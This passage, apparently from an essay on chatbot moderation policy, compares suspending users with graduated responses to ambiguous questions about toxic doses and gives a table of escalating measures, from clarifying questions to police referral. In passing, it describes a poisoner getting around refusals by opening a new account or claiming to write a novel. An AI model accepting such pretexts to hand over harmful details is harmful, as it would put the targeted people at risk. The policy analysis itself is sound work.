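The nurse learns from the harsh policy to leave out anything alarming or to use another service. The graduated policy lets her say where she works, get help with ordinary safe dosing, and ask a poison centre what dose is toxic. She may find this slow, and verified access would serve her better. The novelist hardly needs the real toxic dose, since readers won't check it, and can get help writing the characters' suspicions instead.

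For a person in despair, the suspension ends the conversation just when they need help, and it suggests that honesty would have brought the police. In the graduated response, the chatbot asks directly whether they are in danger and makes it easy to say yes. If they do, it can direct them to the crisis line, emergency help or a trusted contact. If they lie, the helpline number is still on the screen, though some people will close the window anyway.

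The poisoner gets no dose under either policy. Under the suspension policy, the poisoner opens another account and claims to be writing a novel. Under the graduated policy, the poisoner makes the same claim a minute later in the same conversation and gets help with a novel. If the poisoner raged about a spouse last week, a safety summary may connect the two conversations. Asking how to keep a particular person's doctor from becoming suspicious would then justify human review, and a credible threat would justify calling the police.

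Neither policy detects a careful poisoner who asks once, gets no answer and looks up the dose in a library. Suspension might scare a half-hearted poisoner into giving up, which is a real advantage of the harsh policy. But that policy also penalises the viewer, the nurse, the novelist and the person in despair for asking the same question, and it makes the person in despair less likely to ask for help. For an ambiguous first question, the graduated policy seems clearly better.

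### When to skip the mild steps

The balance changes as the evidence of intent gets stronger or the possible harm grows. In the table, "fair" evidence means at least one randomised trial with human users, even if it took place on social media. The last column marks the cases where a company can reasonably impose a ban or call the police without trying a milder response first.

| Response, from mild to severe | Where it fits | Evidence that it improves behaviour or safety | Immediate ban or referral defensible? |
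|---|---|---|---|
| Safe completion or clarifying question | Ambiguous request with no other warning sign | Weak: mostly reasoning about incentives | No |
| Fallback to a weaker model | Request that is risky only because the new model is so capable | Weak: reports of false alarms, no measured benefit | No |
| Crisis line or trusted contact | Signs of suicide or self-harm | Weak for chatbots; therapy research supports explaining the rules in advance | No ban; emergency help if a life is in immediate danger |
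| Safety summary | Warning signs spread over several conversations | Moderate for the model's answers, from OpenAI's own tests; none for users' candour | Not because of a summary alone |
| Explained warning | First clear but limited violation | Fair: small effects on Twitter, fading with repetition or within weeks | No |
| Strikes or a short suspension, with appeal | Repeated violations after a clear warning | Weak for AI users | Only if the conduct becomes more serious |
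| Permanent ban | Organised fraud, sexual abuse of children, or serious work towards weapons of mass destruction | Mixed: good for closing forums, weaker where people can easily return | **Yes**, once a person has reviewed strong evidence |
| Police referral | Credible threat to other people | Mixed: may prevent an attack, may also discourage disclosure | **Yes**, and a ban alone is not enough |
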